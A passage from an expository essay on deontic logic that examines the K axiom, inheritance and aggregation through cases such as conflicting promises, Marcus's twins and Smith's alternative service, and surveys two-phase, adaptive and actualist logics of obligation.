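| K and O⊤ | everything | 16 |

Inheritance and K each add five duties, but the ones K adds are worse. Every duty that inheritance adds follows from one of your promises, so you fulfil it by keeping that promise. K adds duties that require more than you promised, such as avoiding Jones and withholding the letter, and it also adds the impossible duty O⊥. K is therefore partly responsible for the problem. But it doesn't make everything obligatory: "you give Tom his letter" implies neither j nor ¬j, so K doesn't make it a duty.

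Adding O⊤ removes that last restraint, because K and O⊤ together give inheritance, which lets us infer Oq from O(¬j∧q). Goble concludes that a logic that has K and allows conflicts should rule out obligatory tautologies altogether.

We can derive nothing from Ada's conflict with K alone if she could also spend the afternoon at home. Her duties then have the same pattern as the promises to Jane and her brother, where K held vacuously. It is rather arbitrary that this option should matter, since it does nothing to ease her conflict. Under a stronger form of K that Goble considers, it makes no difference. This form allows us to infer Oq from O(p→q) and Or whenever r necessarily implies p. Let c be "Ada goes to the circus" and m "Ada attends the meeting". Since m is equivalent to ¬m→(m∧q), and c implies ¬m, we can infer O(m∧q) from Om and Oc. Because q can be any proposition, it follows that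 Ada ought to attend the meeting and do anything else whatsoever.

### Are there real conflicts?

All this matters only if duties really can conflict. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy bases on Lemmon's work, you have agreed to meet a friend for lunch when your child starts choking. You can't keep the appointment and also rush your child to the hospital, but the choice is obvious. In W. D. Ross's terms, you have a *prima facie* duty to meet your friend, which other duties can outweigh, but your duty *all things considered* is to go to the hospital. Defenders of SDL can say that O stands only for all-things-considered duties, and that these never conflict.

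Ruth Barcan Marcus's example from 1980 is harder to deal with. Twins are in danger, and you can save either but not both. Your duties to save them come from the same principle and have equal force, so neither outweighs the other, and the conflict can't come from an ambiguity between, say, a moral and a legal "ought". Jean-Paul Sartre's student felt that he ought to join the Free French forces and also stay with his mother. His case raises a different difficulty, because his duties may be too unlike to compare. In 1973 Bas van Fraassen argued that the possibility of such conflicts exposes serious flaws in the foundations of SDL.

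Conflicts like these can arise from consistent moral principles. Marcus's principle of saving lives creates no conflict until two people need saving at once. Bernard Williams had already stressed in the 1960s that moral conflicts are contingent, as Beirlaen (2011) explains in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*. Williams therefore wanted deontic logic to allow them, and he rejected aggregation. Beirlaen defends this account of moral conflict but thinks rejecting every use of aggregation is too crude.

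A defender of SDL could insist that one twin's claim is always stronger, even if nobody can tell which, but this is hard to believe about twins. The more common reply is that, all things considered, you have no duty to save either twin in particular, but you do have a duty to save one or the other. Without this disjunctive duty, as Goble points out, it would be permissible to save neither.

Goble shows how to derive all-things-considered duties of this sort from prima facie ones. His procedure goes through the prima facie duties from the weightiest down and keeps each one compatible with all those already kept. If two duties have equal weight or can't be compared, the procedure is repeated with them in the other order. Whatever follows from the kept duties in every such order is a duty all things considered. The procedure has to run in steps because a duty that defeats another may itself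 be defeated. For example, you might have promised your friend a lunch with your phone switched off, despite a weaker duty to leave it on in case your sister rang. The hospital overrides the lunch, so the duty to leave your phone on applies after all.

Duties defined in this way satisfy inheritance, aggregation and the no-conflict axiom, and therefore K. They also give the right result in the case of Tom's letter. Suppose you have made the two promises about Jones and also have duties to visit Tom and not to visit him without handing over the letter. Some orders retain the promise to Jones and others the promise to Smith, but every order retains both duties about Tom. So you ought to deliver the letter, whichever promise is retained.

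The result for Jones is less satisfying. The duty to save one twin or the other is a real duty, but the corresponding duty for the promises is to meet Jones or not meet him, which is a tautology. If the promises have equal weight, then all things considered you have no duty about meeting Jones that you could break. Perhaps that is right, but it is a strange result of having promised twice. The defence also restricts SDL to duties that have survived every conflict. Statutes and club rules can conflict, and we reason about prima facie duties as well as final ones, so we need another logic for working out which duties survive.

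### The unannounced guest

Some philosophers object to K even where no duties conflict. Hansson supposes that you have a duty to come to a conference and a duty not to come unannounced. Let c be "you come" and n "you give notice that you are coming":

1. Oc, a premise.
2. O(c→n), a premise.
3. On, from 1 and 2 by K.

Hansson rejects line 3, because you should not give notice unless you come. He traces this kind of objection to R. N. McLaughlin, who raised it in 1955, four years after von Wright's first paper. The example resembles Chisholm's story about the neighbours, but it has no premise that you will stay away, or any other premise about what you will do. No contradiction follows from its premises. If the example works, it is a direct counterexample to K.

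Aggregation combines the premises into O(c∧(c→n)), which is equivalent to O(c∧n), the duty to come and give notice. Hansson accepts aggregation, so he has to say that you ought to come and give notice although it is not the case that you ought to give notice. This is a failure of inheritance as well as K, and it has the same form as the case of Professor Procrastinate, who ought to accept and write but perhaps ought not to accept. Someone who already rejects inheritance because of Procrastinate therefore has reason to hesitate before adding K as a separate axiom to recover useful inferences. But for someone who accepts von Fintel's or Blumberg and Hawthorne's explanation of Procrastinate, the conference case adds little evidence against K, because they can explain it the same way.

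The linguistic evidence also resembles that for Procrastinate. Suppose an organiser tells you, "You have to come, and you mustn't come without giving notice, but you don't have to give notice." It is hard to know what the organiser wants. If K failed here, all three statements could be true together, and the instruction should be perfectly sensible. Hansson could reply that the last clause suggests that you may come without giving notice, and that this suggestion, rather than the statement itself, creates the contradiction. That is possible, but "don't have to" would then need a more complicated explanation than it does if K is valid.

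Postponing the duty to give notice doesn't resolve the conference example. If the duty is conditional, c→On, and comes into force only when you arrive, it comes too late to be useful. Indexing the duties to times fails for the same reason. You have to decide about giving notice while you can still come, and at that time both of K's premises are true.

A remaining reply is that On describes an ideal. It means that you give notice in every world where you do all that you ought, which is true because you also come in those worlds. But it doesn't settle whether you should give notice if you are likely to stay at home. This defence keeps K but gives up the idea that On is always good advice.

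### Jane's loan

Żełaniec (2015) raises a different problem in *On the Usefulness of the Kripke-Principle in Applied Deontic Logic*, starting from everyone's duty to repay money if they have borrowed it. People who never borrow fulfil this duty without doing anything. Suppose that Jane ought to borrow money, perhaps because her family has no other means of support. Let b be "Jane borrows money" and r "Jane repays the money she has borrowed". From O(b→r) and Ob, K gives Or, which says that Jane ought to repay the money she has borrowed. Żełaniec thinks common sense plainly denies this, because she hasn't borrowed anything yet.

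Giving up K would not be enough to avoid this conclusion, which can be derived without K or inheritance. Nobody can repay borrowed money without having borrowed it, so r is equivalent to b∧r. Aggregation combines Jane's two duties into O(b∧(b→r)), which by replacement is equivalent to O(b∧r) and therefore to Or. This derivation fails for the conference because you can give notice and then not come, so n is not equivalent to c∧n.

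The equivalence also makes the conclusion look less absurd. "Jane ought to borrow money and repay it" is what one would expect from the two premises. "Jane ought to repay the money" sounds wrong because it suggests that a lender could already demand payment, but the formula Or doesn't mean that. To express the lender's claim we need b→Or, under which the duty to repay begins with the loan. Żełaniec notes that legal codes usually state conditional obligations in this form. The Dutch Civil Code, for example, provides that an obligation with a condition precedent takes effect only when the uncertain event it depends on happens. If the duty to repay has this form, K can't be applied to it.

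Żełaniec anticipates a reply that indexes the duties to times, on which Jane may already have a duty to repay, at some later date, the money that she will have borrowed by the day after tomorrow. He objects that she could fall ill or find no willing lender, and that if she never borrows, we have only the original conditional duty and not the "plain robust" duty to repay that K is supposed to yield. But O(b∧r) is stronger than O(b→r), because Jane breaks O(b∧r) if she doesn't borrow, even if illness stops her. Żełaniec himself observes that such obstacles usually excuse us for breaking a duty without cancelling it, and this should apply to the duty to borrow and repay as much as to the duty to borrow.

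He also suggests that r may be ambiguous, meaning "repay money actually borrowed" in the conditional and "repay the money she ought to borrow" in the conclusion. If so, the argument would equivocate and would not be an instance of K. On the reading above, r means the same thing throughout.

Another of Żełaniec's examples involves a promise. You promise a friend that you will tell her if you see another person, O., again. You also have a duty to see O., but you don't. By K, you ought to tell your friend that you have seen O., which would be a lie. The reply about timing works here as it did for the child who dawdled on the way home from school. While you can still see O., the conclusion amounts to a duty to lie only if we assume that you won't.

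Żełaniec's tax example, where someone ought to declare his income and pay tax on it, may not involve K. He remarks that a tax office would be baffled to receive "tax on my yearly income" from someone who had declared no income. He takes this to suggest a single duty to declare and pay, O(p∧q), rather than two separate duties. K needs separate premises, so if there is only one duty, deriving a duty to pay from it requires inheritance instead. The example is then like Weinberger's piano, which one ought to play with the window closed.

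### Is the semantics to blame?

Żełaniec thinks K owes part of its appeal to logicians' use of ideal worlds to picture duties. He argues that even in an acceptable world, Jane might fail to borrow money because no lender is available, without anyone having done wrong. If p can be false at an acceptable world while Op is true, then Op does not mean "true at every acceptable world". This is an objection to the truth condition for O, and it doesn't give us a counterexample to K until we have another truth condition.

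Żełaniec proposes to understand duties as relations between people and states of affairs in this world, comparable to how easy it is for someone to do something. It may be easy for you to graduate with top marks, and easy to get a good job once you have, yet not easy for you to get a good job. K therefore fails for "it is easy", much as it fails for "it is likely". It fails for ease because small difficulties add up to a large one, and Żełaniec would need to show that something similar happens when we combine duties.

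He also questions von Wright's proof that K is a tautology. Von Wright divides what Jane might do into four combinations, according to whether she borrows and whether she repays. By K, if every combination without borrowing is forbidden, and so is borrowing without repaying, then every combination without repaying is forbidden. Żełaniec objects that "Jane doesn't borrow the money, and she repays it" makes no sense. He is right, but the proof works without that combination, because the conclusion concerns only combinations where she doesn't repay. The objection succeeds only if "she doesn't repay it" is also senseless when there is no loan. In that case r lacks a truth value in some worlds, and every principle of SDL needs restating, not just K.

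### Smith's alternative service

The best evidence for K is an argument that John Horty made prominent, following a concern that van Fraassen raised in 1973 and credited to Robert Stalnaker. Another man named Smith lives in a country whose laws require him to fight in the army (f) or perform alternative national service (s). His religion forbids him to fight:

1. O(f∨s), a premise.
2. O¬f, a premise.
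3. Os, the conclusion.

It seems obvious that Smith ought to perform alternative service. Since f∨s is equivalent to ¬f→s, the argument is an instance of K.

Goble uses the Smith argument against the proposal to avoid conflicts by giving each source of duty its own operator, so that the law and Smith's religion can never contradict each other. The law doesn't require Smith to perform alternative service, since he could fight instead, and his religion doesn't require it either. The conclusion that he ought to perform it is true only of an "ought" that covers both sources. Goble also thinks the argument looks just as good for prima facie duties as for all-things-considered ones, so restricting SDL to all-things-considered duties would not account for all of the argument's appeal.

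Perhaps we don't need the conclusion that Smith ought to perform alternative service (Os), because he will perform it if he obeys both the law and his religion. Horty replies that deontic logic should describe Smith's situation as well as guide his behaviour. Suppose that if Smith ought to perform alternative service, he ought to enrol in a training programme. Without Os, we can't infer that he ought to enrol.

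The argument doesn't settle the matter for K, however, as Nair shows in *Consequences of Reasoning with Conflicting Obligations*. Nair compares it with an equally convincing use of inheritance, in which drivers ought to drive at less than fifty miles an hour and therefore ought to drive at less than a hundred. If both patterns are valid, the promises about Jones again make everything obligatory:

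1. O(j∨q), from Oj by inheritance.
2. Oq, from 1 and O¬j by the pattern of the Smith argument.

Nair points out that no logic can accept both patterns and avoid this result if it has two standard features: adding premises never invalidates an inference, and anything we have derived can be used as a further premise. Nair thinks it misdescribes the reasoning to say that the Smith argument is valid only with a hidden premise, such as that his duties don't conflict. When a reliable witness tells us that John smokes, we reason well if we conclude that he does, even though the conclusion could be false and we haven't assumed that reliable witnesses are never wrong. The Smith argument may likewise be good reasoning without being valid.

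On Nair's account, we reason well when we treat our premises as reasons and ask what follows from them. The requirement to fight or serve is a reason in its own right, so we may combine it with the ban on fighting. But O(j∨q) holds only because of the promise to Jones, so it gives you no reason to do q once you set that promise aside. If this is correct, the Smith argument is evidence for a rule that resembles K but has exceptions, rather than for K as an axiom.

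Hansson's conference is not one of these exceptions, because the duty not to come unannounced is a requirement in its own right and doesn't conflict with the duty to come. Since c→n is equivalent to ¬c∨n, the conference argument also has the same form as the argument about Smith: you ought to stay away or give notice, and you ought not to stay away, so you ought to give notice. Anyone who accepts the conclusion about Smith but rejects the one about the conference must therefore appeal to something other than logical form.

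The obvious difference between the cases is what happens if the person breaks the other duty. If Smith signs up for alternative service and then fights, signing up may do no harm, whereas giving notice and then staying away misleads the organisers. We can remove this difference by supposing that places in the service are scarce, so that if Smith signs up and then fights, he deprives another objector of a place. It probably still sounds right that he ought to sign up, as long as he can still refuse to fight. If so, Hansson's verdict on the conference seems to depend on the thought that you might not come, which is not among the premises.

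## Logics that keep inheritance and give up aggregation

Nair showed that if duties can conflict, the Smith argument and inheritance cannot both be valid in a logic that works in the ordinary way. The leading proposals keep inheritance and give up aggregation. They also give up K, because it is equivalent to aggregation under inheritance.

### Commands instead of values

Bas van Fraassen argued for such a logic in *Values and the Heart's Command* (1973). He opposed the axiological thesis, which holds that we ought to do exactly what some scale of values ranks as better overall. *On the Non-Neutrality of Deontic Logic* (Innala 2000) reconstructs his argument as follows. The view that some conflicts of duty have no resolution is tenable in ethics. The axiological thesis excludes such conflicts, since nothing can be both better and worse than its alternative on a single scale. Deontic logic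 should not rest on a thesis that excludes a tenable position in ethics, so it should not rest on the axiological thesis.

Innala replies that no deontic logic could be as neutral as van Fraassen wants, and that other branches of logic aren't neutral either. For example, a logic of time for Newton's universe differs considerably from one for Einstein's. That seems right, but it only shows that a logic doesn't have to be neutral. Someone who believes in unresolvable conflicts still needs a logic that allows them.

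Van Fraassen's first alternative defines obligation in terms of commands. As Goble presents it in his chapter of the handbook by Gabbay and colleagues, Op is true when some command in force can be obeyed, but only if p is true. If one command tells you to meet Jones and another tells you not to, Oj and O¬j are both true. O(j∧¬j) is false because no single command requires both, so aggregation fails. Inheritance holds because whatever follows from p is also necessary for obeying any command that requires p.

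### Chellas's logic and Goble's P

Like van Fraassen's logic, Chellas's minimal deontic logic adds only inheritance and the no-impossible-duty axiom, ¬O⊥, to classical propositional logic. In its neighbourhood models, a world's list contains every superset of any set on it and never contains the empty set. Goble's logic P also has O⊤, which Chellas and van Fraassen leave out. Logicians often call P "minimal deontic logic" too, so readers have to check whether an author's version includes O⊤.

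Given inheritance, the two axioms of P amount only to the assumption that some things are obligatory and others are not. Goble (2003), in *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I*, points out that adding either aggregation or K alone to P yields standard deontic logic (SDL), including the no-conflict axiom.

Goble's semantics for P ranks worlds from better to worse. Op is true when p is true at some world and at every world at least as good as that one. If every world is at least as good as itself, and the ranking is transitive and compares every pair of worlds, the logic is SDL. Dropping the requirement that the ranking compare every pair gives P.

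Sartre's student shows how this allows conflicts. In one world he joins the Free French, in another he stays with his mother, and neither world is at least as good as the other. The only world at least as good as the first is that world itself, so he ought to join. By the same reasoning, he ought to stay. But he doesn't do both in any world, so he has no duty to do both.

Marcus's twins fit this semantics less well. If saving one twin is exactly as good as saving the other, each world is at least as good as the other, and neither twin is saved in both. The only duty that follows is to save one or the other. A duty to save each twin would require the two worlds to be incomparable, which is strange when the twins have equal claims.

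### Several standards

The twins are easier to describe with several standards, each of which has its own acceptable worlds. Op is then true when there is at least one standard for which p is true at every acceptable world. A standard could be a legal code, a religion, a single promise or the claim of one twin.

Schotch and Jennings (1981), in *Non-Kripkean Deontic Logic*, weaken aggregation instead of abandoning it. From any n+1 duties, their axiom derives a duty to fulfil at least two of them together. If n is 2, it says:

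(Op ∧ Oq ∧ Or) → O((p∧q) ∨ (p∧r) ∨ (q∧r))

If n is 1, the axiom is ordinary aggregation. The axiom holds if there are only n standards, because at least two of any n+1 duties must then come from the same standard. That standard requires both of them together, so it also requires the weaker disjunction.

This axiom limits how many pairwise incompatible obligations you can have. Suppose you promise to spend all of Friday alone with Jones, and you make the same promise to Smith and to Tom. No two of these promises are compatible, so if n is 2, the axiom gives O⊥. A logic with ¬O⊥ therefore rules out your situation, although it allows two such promises. We could raise n to 3, but then four promises would cause the same problem. Since there is no obvious limit on how many incompatible promises a person can make, it is hard to justify any particular n. If we set no limit, we are left with P.

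In *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part II* (2004), Goble uses several standards to separate two senses of "ought". The indefinite "ought", Oₑp, means that at least one standard requires p. The core "ought", Oₐp, means that every standard does. If each standard ranks worlds as SDL requires, Oₐ obeys all of SDL while Oₑ obeys only P. A mixed version of K connects them:

Oₐ(p→q) → (Oₑp → Oₑq)

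If *every* standard requires Smith to fight or serve, we can use this principle to derive that he ought to perform alternative service. But in Horty's story, only the law requires him to fight or serve, and only his religion forbids him to fight.

Two operators also help with permission. Meheus, Beirlaen and Van De Putte, in *Avoiding Deontic Explosion by Contextually Restricting Aggregation*, describe Yilmaz, whose religion forbids alcohol but whose country's laws permit it. In P, "permitted" means "not forbidden", so these two facts contradict each other. With two operators, we can say that some standard forbids Yilmaz to drink but not every standard does.

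Goble also allows some standards to outrank others, as when one body of law is superior to another. He counts q as at least as obligatory as p if, for every standard that requires p, some standard of the same or higher rank requires q. It follows that posting or burning a letter is always at least as obligatory as posting it. This means only that any standard that requires you to post the letter also requires you to post it or burn it, though it sounds like an even worse version of Ross's paradox.

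### What these logics block and what they lose

All these logics handle the two promises about Jones without explosion. Each promise is treated as a separate standard. You meet Jones in every world that is acceptable by the first standard and in none that is acceptable by the second, but both standards allow you to burn Tom's letter or not. So Oj and O¬j are both true, and you have no duty to burn the letter.

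Ross's and Prior's paradoxes remain because both derivations need only inheritance. The Good Samaritan story becomes consistent, since O¬r and O(h∧r) can both be true, but it still follows that there ought to have been a robbery. Forrester's premises no longer produce a contradiction, but they imply that Smith has both a duty to murder Jones and a duty not to. This is hardly an improvement, because a contradiction would at least prompt us to look for a mistake in the translation.

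The Smith argument is no longer valid, and neither is the inference that you ought to deliver Tom's letter. Losing the second is especially awkward, because the duty to visit Tom and the duty not to visit without the letter could easily come from the same standard, which would then also require you to deliver the letter. But the formulas Ot and O(t→l) don't show where the duties come from, so the logic has to allow for their coming from different standards. According to Goble, van Fraassen already thought his first system was too weak and looked for a way to restore some aggregation.

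### Van Fraassen's puzzle

The natural idea is to aggregate two duties whenever it is possible to fulfil both. This principle, consistent aggregation, would never combine Oj and O¬j, but it gives the right result in a variant of van Fraassen's example that van der Torre and Tan (2000), in *Two-Phase Deontic Logic*, discuss. One command is to honour your father or your mother, and another is not to honour your mother. Let f be "you honour your father" and m "you honour your mother":

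1. O(f∨m), a premise.
2. O¬m, a premise.
3. O(f∧¬m), from 1 and 2 by consistent aggregation and replacement of equivalents.
4. Of, from 3 by inheritance.

This is the Smith argument in biblical dress. The trouble comes when we apply inheritance first. Let q be "you burn Tom's letter", and start from the two promises about Jones:

1. Oj, a premise.
2. O¬j, a premise.
3. O(j∨q), from 1 by inheritance.
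4. O(q∧¬j), from 2 and 3 by consistent aggregation and replacement.
5. Oq, from 4 by inheritance.

Line 4 is acceptable if we look only at the two duties it combines, because you can fulfil both by avoiding Jones and burning the letter. We can likewise derive a duty not to burn it. In fact, everything except a contradiction becomes obligatory, so restricting aggregation has achieved almost nothing.

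A stricter condition on aggregation doesn't help. By inheritance, Oj gives O(j∨q) and O¬j gives O(¬j∨q), and the conjunction of j∨q and ¬j∨q is equivalent to q. Suppose we allow aggregation only when the conjunction meets some condition, and that equivalent sentences either all meet the condition or all fail it. Then one conflict makes every q that meets the condition obligatory. Meheus and colleagues credit Goble with this general argument. If the condition is that the conjunction be permitted, for example, everything permitted becomes obligatory, so your two promises about Jones would leave you no choice about anything else.

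Van Fraassen wondered whether a logic of ought-statements alone could distinguish the good cases from the bad ones, or whether we need a language that also describes the commands behind those statements. The two derivations suggest why he asked, since someone has commanded you to honour your father or your mother, but nobody has commanded you to meet Jones or burn the letter.

Van der Torre and Tan knew of no earlier discussion of the puzzle. Parent and van der Torre have since included it in a survey of examples for comparing deontic logics. A similar problem affects reasons. Giordani (2020) finds that two intuitive principles about how reasons give rise to other reasons, consistent closure and consistent conjunction, together lead to explosion.

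### Aggregate first, weaken afterwards

Nair's argument relies on two standard features, that conclusions can be freely used as premises and that adding premises never invalidates an inference. Two ways of repairing consistent aggregation each give up one of these features.

Van der Torre and Tan give up the first. They divide a derivation into two phases and use a different operator in each, O₁ and O₂. Replacement of equivalents holds in both phases, and the other rules are:

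- Every premise is an O₁ duty.
- From O₁p and O₁q, infer O₁(p∧q), provided that p and q are consistent with each other.
- From O₁p, infer O₂p.
- From O₂p, infer O₂q whenever q follows logically from p.

There is no way back from O₂ to O₁, so nobody can aggregate after using inheritance. The argument about honouring your father still works:

1. O₁(f∨m), a premise.
2. O₁¬m, a premise.
3. O₁(f∧¬m), from 1 and 2 by aggregation in the first phase.
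4. O₂(f∧¬m), from 3 by moving to the second phase.
5. O₂f, from 4 by inheritance in the second phase.

The argument for burning the letter fails. We can still derive O₂(j∨q) from O₁j, so Ross's paradox remains, but we can't combine O₂(j∨q) with O₁¬j or O₂¬j. We can't derive O₁(j∨q) either, because the first phase has no inheritance.

Van der Torre and Tan derive this order from a more general requirement. In a system for conditional duties, they label each derived duty with what it would take to fulfil the duties used to derive it. A derivation is acceptable only if one can fulfil the new duty together with those earlier duties. The argument for burning the letter fails this test because it uses two promises that you can't both keep. They then show that we can rearrange any acceptable derivation so that all the aggregation comes before any weakening. Once the steps are in that order, a simple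 consistency check can replace the labels.

They also give the two operators a common semantics, in which O₁ depends on the whole ranking of worlds and O₂ only on the best worlds. In the first phase we build a ranking from the premises, and in the second we look at what holds in the best worlds. For the two promises, the worlds where you meet Jones and the worlds where you don't are incomparable, so the best worlds include both kinds.

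The drawback is that a duty has different consequences when someone imposes it on you than when we derive it. If we infer "You ought to meet Jones or burn the letter" from your promise to meet Jones, we can't combine it with your promise not to meet Jones to conclude that you ought to burn the letter. If your landlord independently requires you to do one or the other, the same statement becomes an O₁ premise, and the conclusion follows. This seems right, and it agrees with Nair's view that only the landlord's demand would be a reason in its own right. But it means that we can't apply the logic to a list of true ought-statements without knowing which of them are basic.

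It matters, too, how we divide up the basic duties. Meheus and colleagues describe Johnson, whose duties come from three sources:

- He ought to pay taxes, and either fight in the army or perform alternative service: O(t∧(f∨s)).
- He ought neither to pay taxes nor to fight: O(¬t∧¬f).
- He ought to pay taxes or donate to charity: O(t∨c).

The first two duties conflict over taxes but not over military service, so it seems that Johnson, like Smith, ought to perform alternative service. In two-phase logic this doesn't follow. We can't aggregate the first two duties because they are inconsistent as wholes, and once we have separated f∨s from the taxes, the logic no longer allows aggregation. If the law had imposed the two parts of the first duty separately, the conclusion would follow.

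### Aggregate until a conflict appears

The other repair allows added premises to invalidate an inference. Meheus and colleagues start from Goble's two operators and read Oₑ as a prima facie duty and Oₐ as a duty all things considered. We could get the Smith argument by writing both its premises with Oₐ, but we would have to know in advance which duties are free of conflict. Their adaptive logic instead lets us infer Oₐp from Oₑp unless the premises show that this is a mistake.

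To keep track of such inferences, they attach a condition to each line of a proof. The condition lists the things that must not go wrong if the line is to stand. For a simple sentence p, what can go wrong is that Oₑp is true and Oₐp is false, which they call an abnormality. If we later prove the abnormality from the premises, we mark every line that depended on its absence, and a marked line no longer counts as proved. Johnson's case goes like this:

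1. Oₑ(t∧(f∨s)), a premise.
2. Oₑ(¬t∧¬f), a premise.
3. Oₑ(f∨s), from 1 by inheritance.
4. Oₑ¬f, from 2 by inheritance.
5. Oₐ(f∨s), from 3, on the condition that there is no abnormality in f, s or f∨s.
6. Oₐ¬f, from 4, on the condition that there is no abnormality in ¬f.
7. Oₐs, from 5 and 6 by the rules of SDL, on both conditions.

Nothing in Johnson's three duties violates these conditions, so line 7 stands, and he ought to perform alternative service. We might try to show in the same way that he ought to pay taxes:

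8. Oₑt, from 1 by inheritance.
9. Oₐt, from 8, on the condition that there is no abnormality in t.
10. Oₑ¬t, from 2 by inheritance.
11. Oₑt ∧ ¬Oₐt, from 8 and 10.

Line 11 follows because if every standard required Johnson to pay, the standard that forbids paying would require something impossible. We derived line 9 on the assumption that this abnormality doesn't hold, so we mark line 9. Since Johnson's duties about taxes conflict, we can't use them with the third premise to show that he ought to donate to charity either.

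Johnson's girlfriend then convinces him that he ought not to perform alternative service. If we add Oₑ¬s as a premise, we have to mark lines 5, 6 and 7, although they were correct before. A proof can also change without a new premise, when we notice a conflict among the old ones. Meheus and colleagues therefore count a conclusion as finally proved only if we can remove any mark it receives in a longer proof by extending that proof further.

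The table compares the results in four logics, all of which have inheritance.

| Conclusion | P | Consistent aggregation | Two-phase logic | Adaptive logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith ought to perform alternative service | no | yes | yes | yes |
| You ought to burn the letter because of the two promises about Jones | no | yes | no | no |
| Johnson ought to perform alternative service | no | yes | no | yes |
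| Johnson ought to donate to charity | no | yes | yes | no |

The two repairs give opposite answers about Johnson. In two-phase logic, he ought to donate because the second and third duties are consistent, and the conflict between the first and second makes no difference. The adaptive logic seems to handle alternative service better. I can see a case for either answer on charity, since Johnson could satisfy the third duty by paying his taxes, but one of his other duties forbids that.

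Abnormalities must be defined so that a single conflict does not block aggregation everywhere. Suppose that p and ¬p are both obligatory, and so is an unrelated sentence q. By inheritance, ¬p∨¬q is obligatory too. If q and ¬p∨¬q were both duties all things considered, ¬p would be one as well, which is impossible because some standard requires p. So either q or ¬p∨¬q must be abnormal, and if we counted every kind of abnormality, we could no longer trust the duty to do q. Meheus and colleagues therefore count abnormalities only in sentence letters, their negations and disjunctions of these, and they ignore a disjunction if one of its parts is already abnormal.

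Sometimes the premises show that something is abnormal but not what. Bob has promised to invite John to his birthday party and has promised to invite Peter, but he has also promised his girlfriend not to invite both, because they quarrel. He can keep any two of these promises. The logic treats both invitations as suspect, so Bob has neither an all-things-considered duty to invite John nor one to invite Peter. In the analogous twins case, one would at least want a duty to save one twin or the other, but Meheus and colleagues need an extension of their logic to derive it.

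In an example from Horty, aggregating the parts of conflicting duties seems to go wrong. You ought to visit your parents over the holidays and tell them you are coming, and you ought to do the same for your spouse's parents, but you can't visit both. In the adaptive logic, only the visits conflict, so you ought to notify both couples, and one of them will wait for you in vain. Meheus and colleagues blame the translation, because you have a reason to notify people only if you are going to visit them. They compare the example with one where your son and daughter get married on the same day in different parts of the country. You can't attend both weddings, but you should still buy both couples a present.

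The comparison is fair, but it makes the logic harder to use. The duties about parents and the duties about weddings have the same form, O(p∧q), so we have to decide which conjunctions may be split before we can use the logic to find conflicts. The same difference exists between closing the door and turning on the light, which are each worth doing alone, and playing the piano with the window closed, where the two parts belong together.

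### Only atomic duties

A more drastic way to keep inheritance is to restrict the language so that the rule has nothing to apply to. In *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) want a logic for systems such as autonomous vehicles and assistive robots, which may have to act on conflicting norms. They use a fragment of Chellas's minimal deontic logic in which the operators for duty and prohibition apply only to a single sentence letter or to another duty or prohibition. If p and q are sentence letters, Op, Fp ("p is forbidden") and OFp are formulas, but O(p∨q) and O(p∧q) are not. The restriction follows an idea from Mīmāṃsā, a Sanskrit school of philosophy, that a command has a single goal.

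Ross's paradox disappears because we can't write down its conclusion. We can't write down the Good Samaritan premise O(h∧r) either. Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that none of the remaining simple duties and prohibitions implies any other, so a computer can treat each of them as a sentence letter and use classical propositional logic. Op and Fp can both be true without anything else following.

This removes the paradoxes, but also the premises of many good arguments. Smith's duty to fight or serve is not a formula, and neither is your duty not to visit Tom without the letter. To recover some of these inferences, Engesser and Ciabattoni add explicit conditional norms. O(s|p) means that s is obligatory given p, and together with p it yields Os. Since the condition can include a prohibition, one could write Smith's legal duty as O(s|Ff), which means that he ought to perform alternative service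 if he is forbidden to fight. His religion forbids him to fight, so Ff holds and Os follows. But whoever writes down the norms has to foresee that someone might be forbidden to fight, whereas in the original argument the duty to serve followed from a law that did not mention this case.

The logic also has no formula stating that you ought to save one twin or the other. Engesser and Ciabattoni deal with conflicts by giving each norm a weight and choosing the action for which the violated norms have the lowest total weight. If the duties to save the twins have equal weight, saving either twin violates one duty and saving neither violates both, so you should still save one of them.

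## Logics that give up or restrict inheritance

In a logic with inheritance, a duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it. To block this inference, we need a truth condition for O on which p can be obligatory while something that follows from p is not. Neighbourhood models allow this, since a world's list of obligatory propositions can include one set of worlds and omit a larger set that contains it, but they don't explain why duties would work this way. The most common explanation is that "ought" compares a proposition with its alternatives, and a proposition can compare well even if something that follows from it compares badly.

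### Comparing the nearest worlds

In *On the semantics and logic of obligation* (1985), Frank Jackson proposes that Op is true when the nearest world where p is true is better than the nearest world where p is false. The nearest world is the one most like the actual world, so the comparison is between what would happen if p were true and what would happen if it weren't. One of the two worlds is always the actual one. Philosophers call this view actualism because an act's evaluation depends on what would actually result from it, even if something better could have.

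Suppose again that a review by Professor Procrastinate is worth 10, a review by someone else 6, and no review 0. He is in fact going to decline, and if he accepted, he wouldn't write the review:

| World | Distance from the actual world | Value |
|---|---|---|
| He declines | 0 | 6 |
| He accepts and doesn't write | 1 | 0 |
| He accepts and writes | 2 | 10 |

The nearest world where he accepts has value 0, and the actual world has value 6. So Oa is false, and he ought not to accept. The nearest world where he accepts and writes has value 10, which is better than 6, so O(a∧w) is true and inheritance fails. Aggregation fails too, because O¬a and O(a∧w) are both true, but O⊥ never is, since no contradiction is true in any world. The no-conflict axiom holds, because two worlds can't each be better than the other.

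K fails in Hansson's conference example, where you ought to come (c) and ought not to come without giving notice (n). Suppose you are going to stay at home without giving notice, which has a value of 5. The nearest alternative is that you give notice and still stay at home (0), the next is that you give notice and come (10), and the most remote is that you come unannounced (3). Oc is true because the nearest world where you come (10) is better than the nearest where you don't (5). O(c→n) is true because staying at home without notice (5) is better than coming unannounced (3). But On is false because the nearest world where you give notice (0) is worse than the nearest where you don't (5). Hansson wanted this result, which depends on what you would do after giving notice.

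Jackson's own case against aggregation involves no contradiction. Attila and Genghis are driving their chariots towards each other, and neither will swerve. If either swerved, the other wouldn't, and there would be no collision. If both swerved, the collision would be worse. On Jackson's semantics, Attila ought to swerve and Genghis ought to swerve, but it ought not to be that both do.

Jackson's definition assumes a single nearest world where p is true and a single nearest world where it is false. In 1990, Lou Goble developed a version that drops this assumption and compares the nearest worlds of each kind, however many there are.

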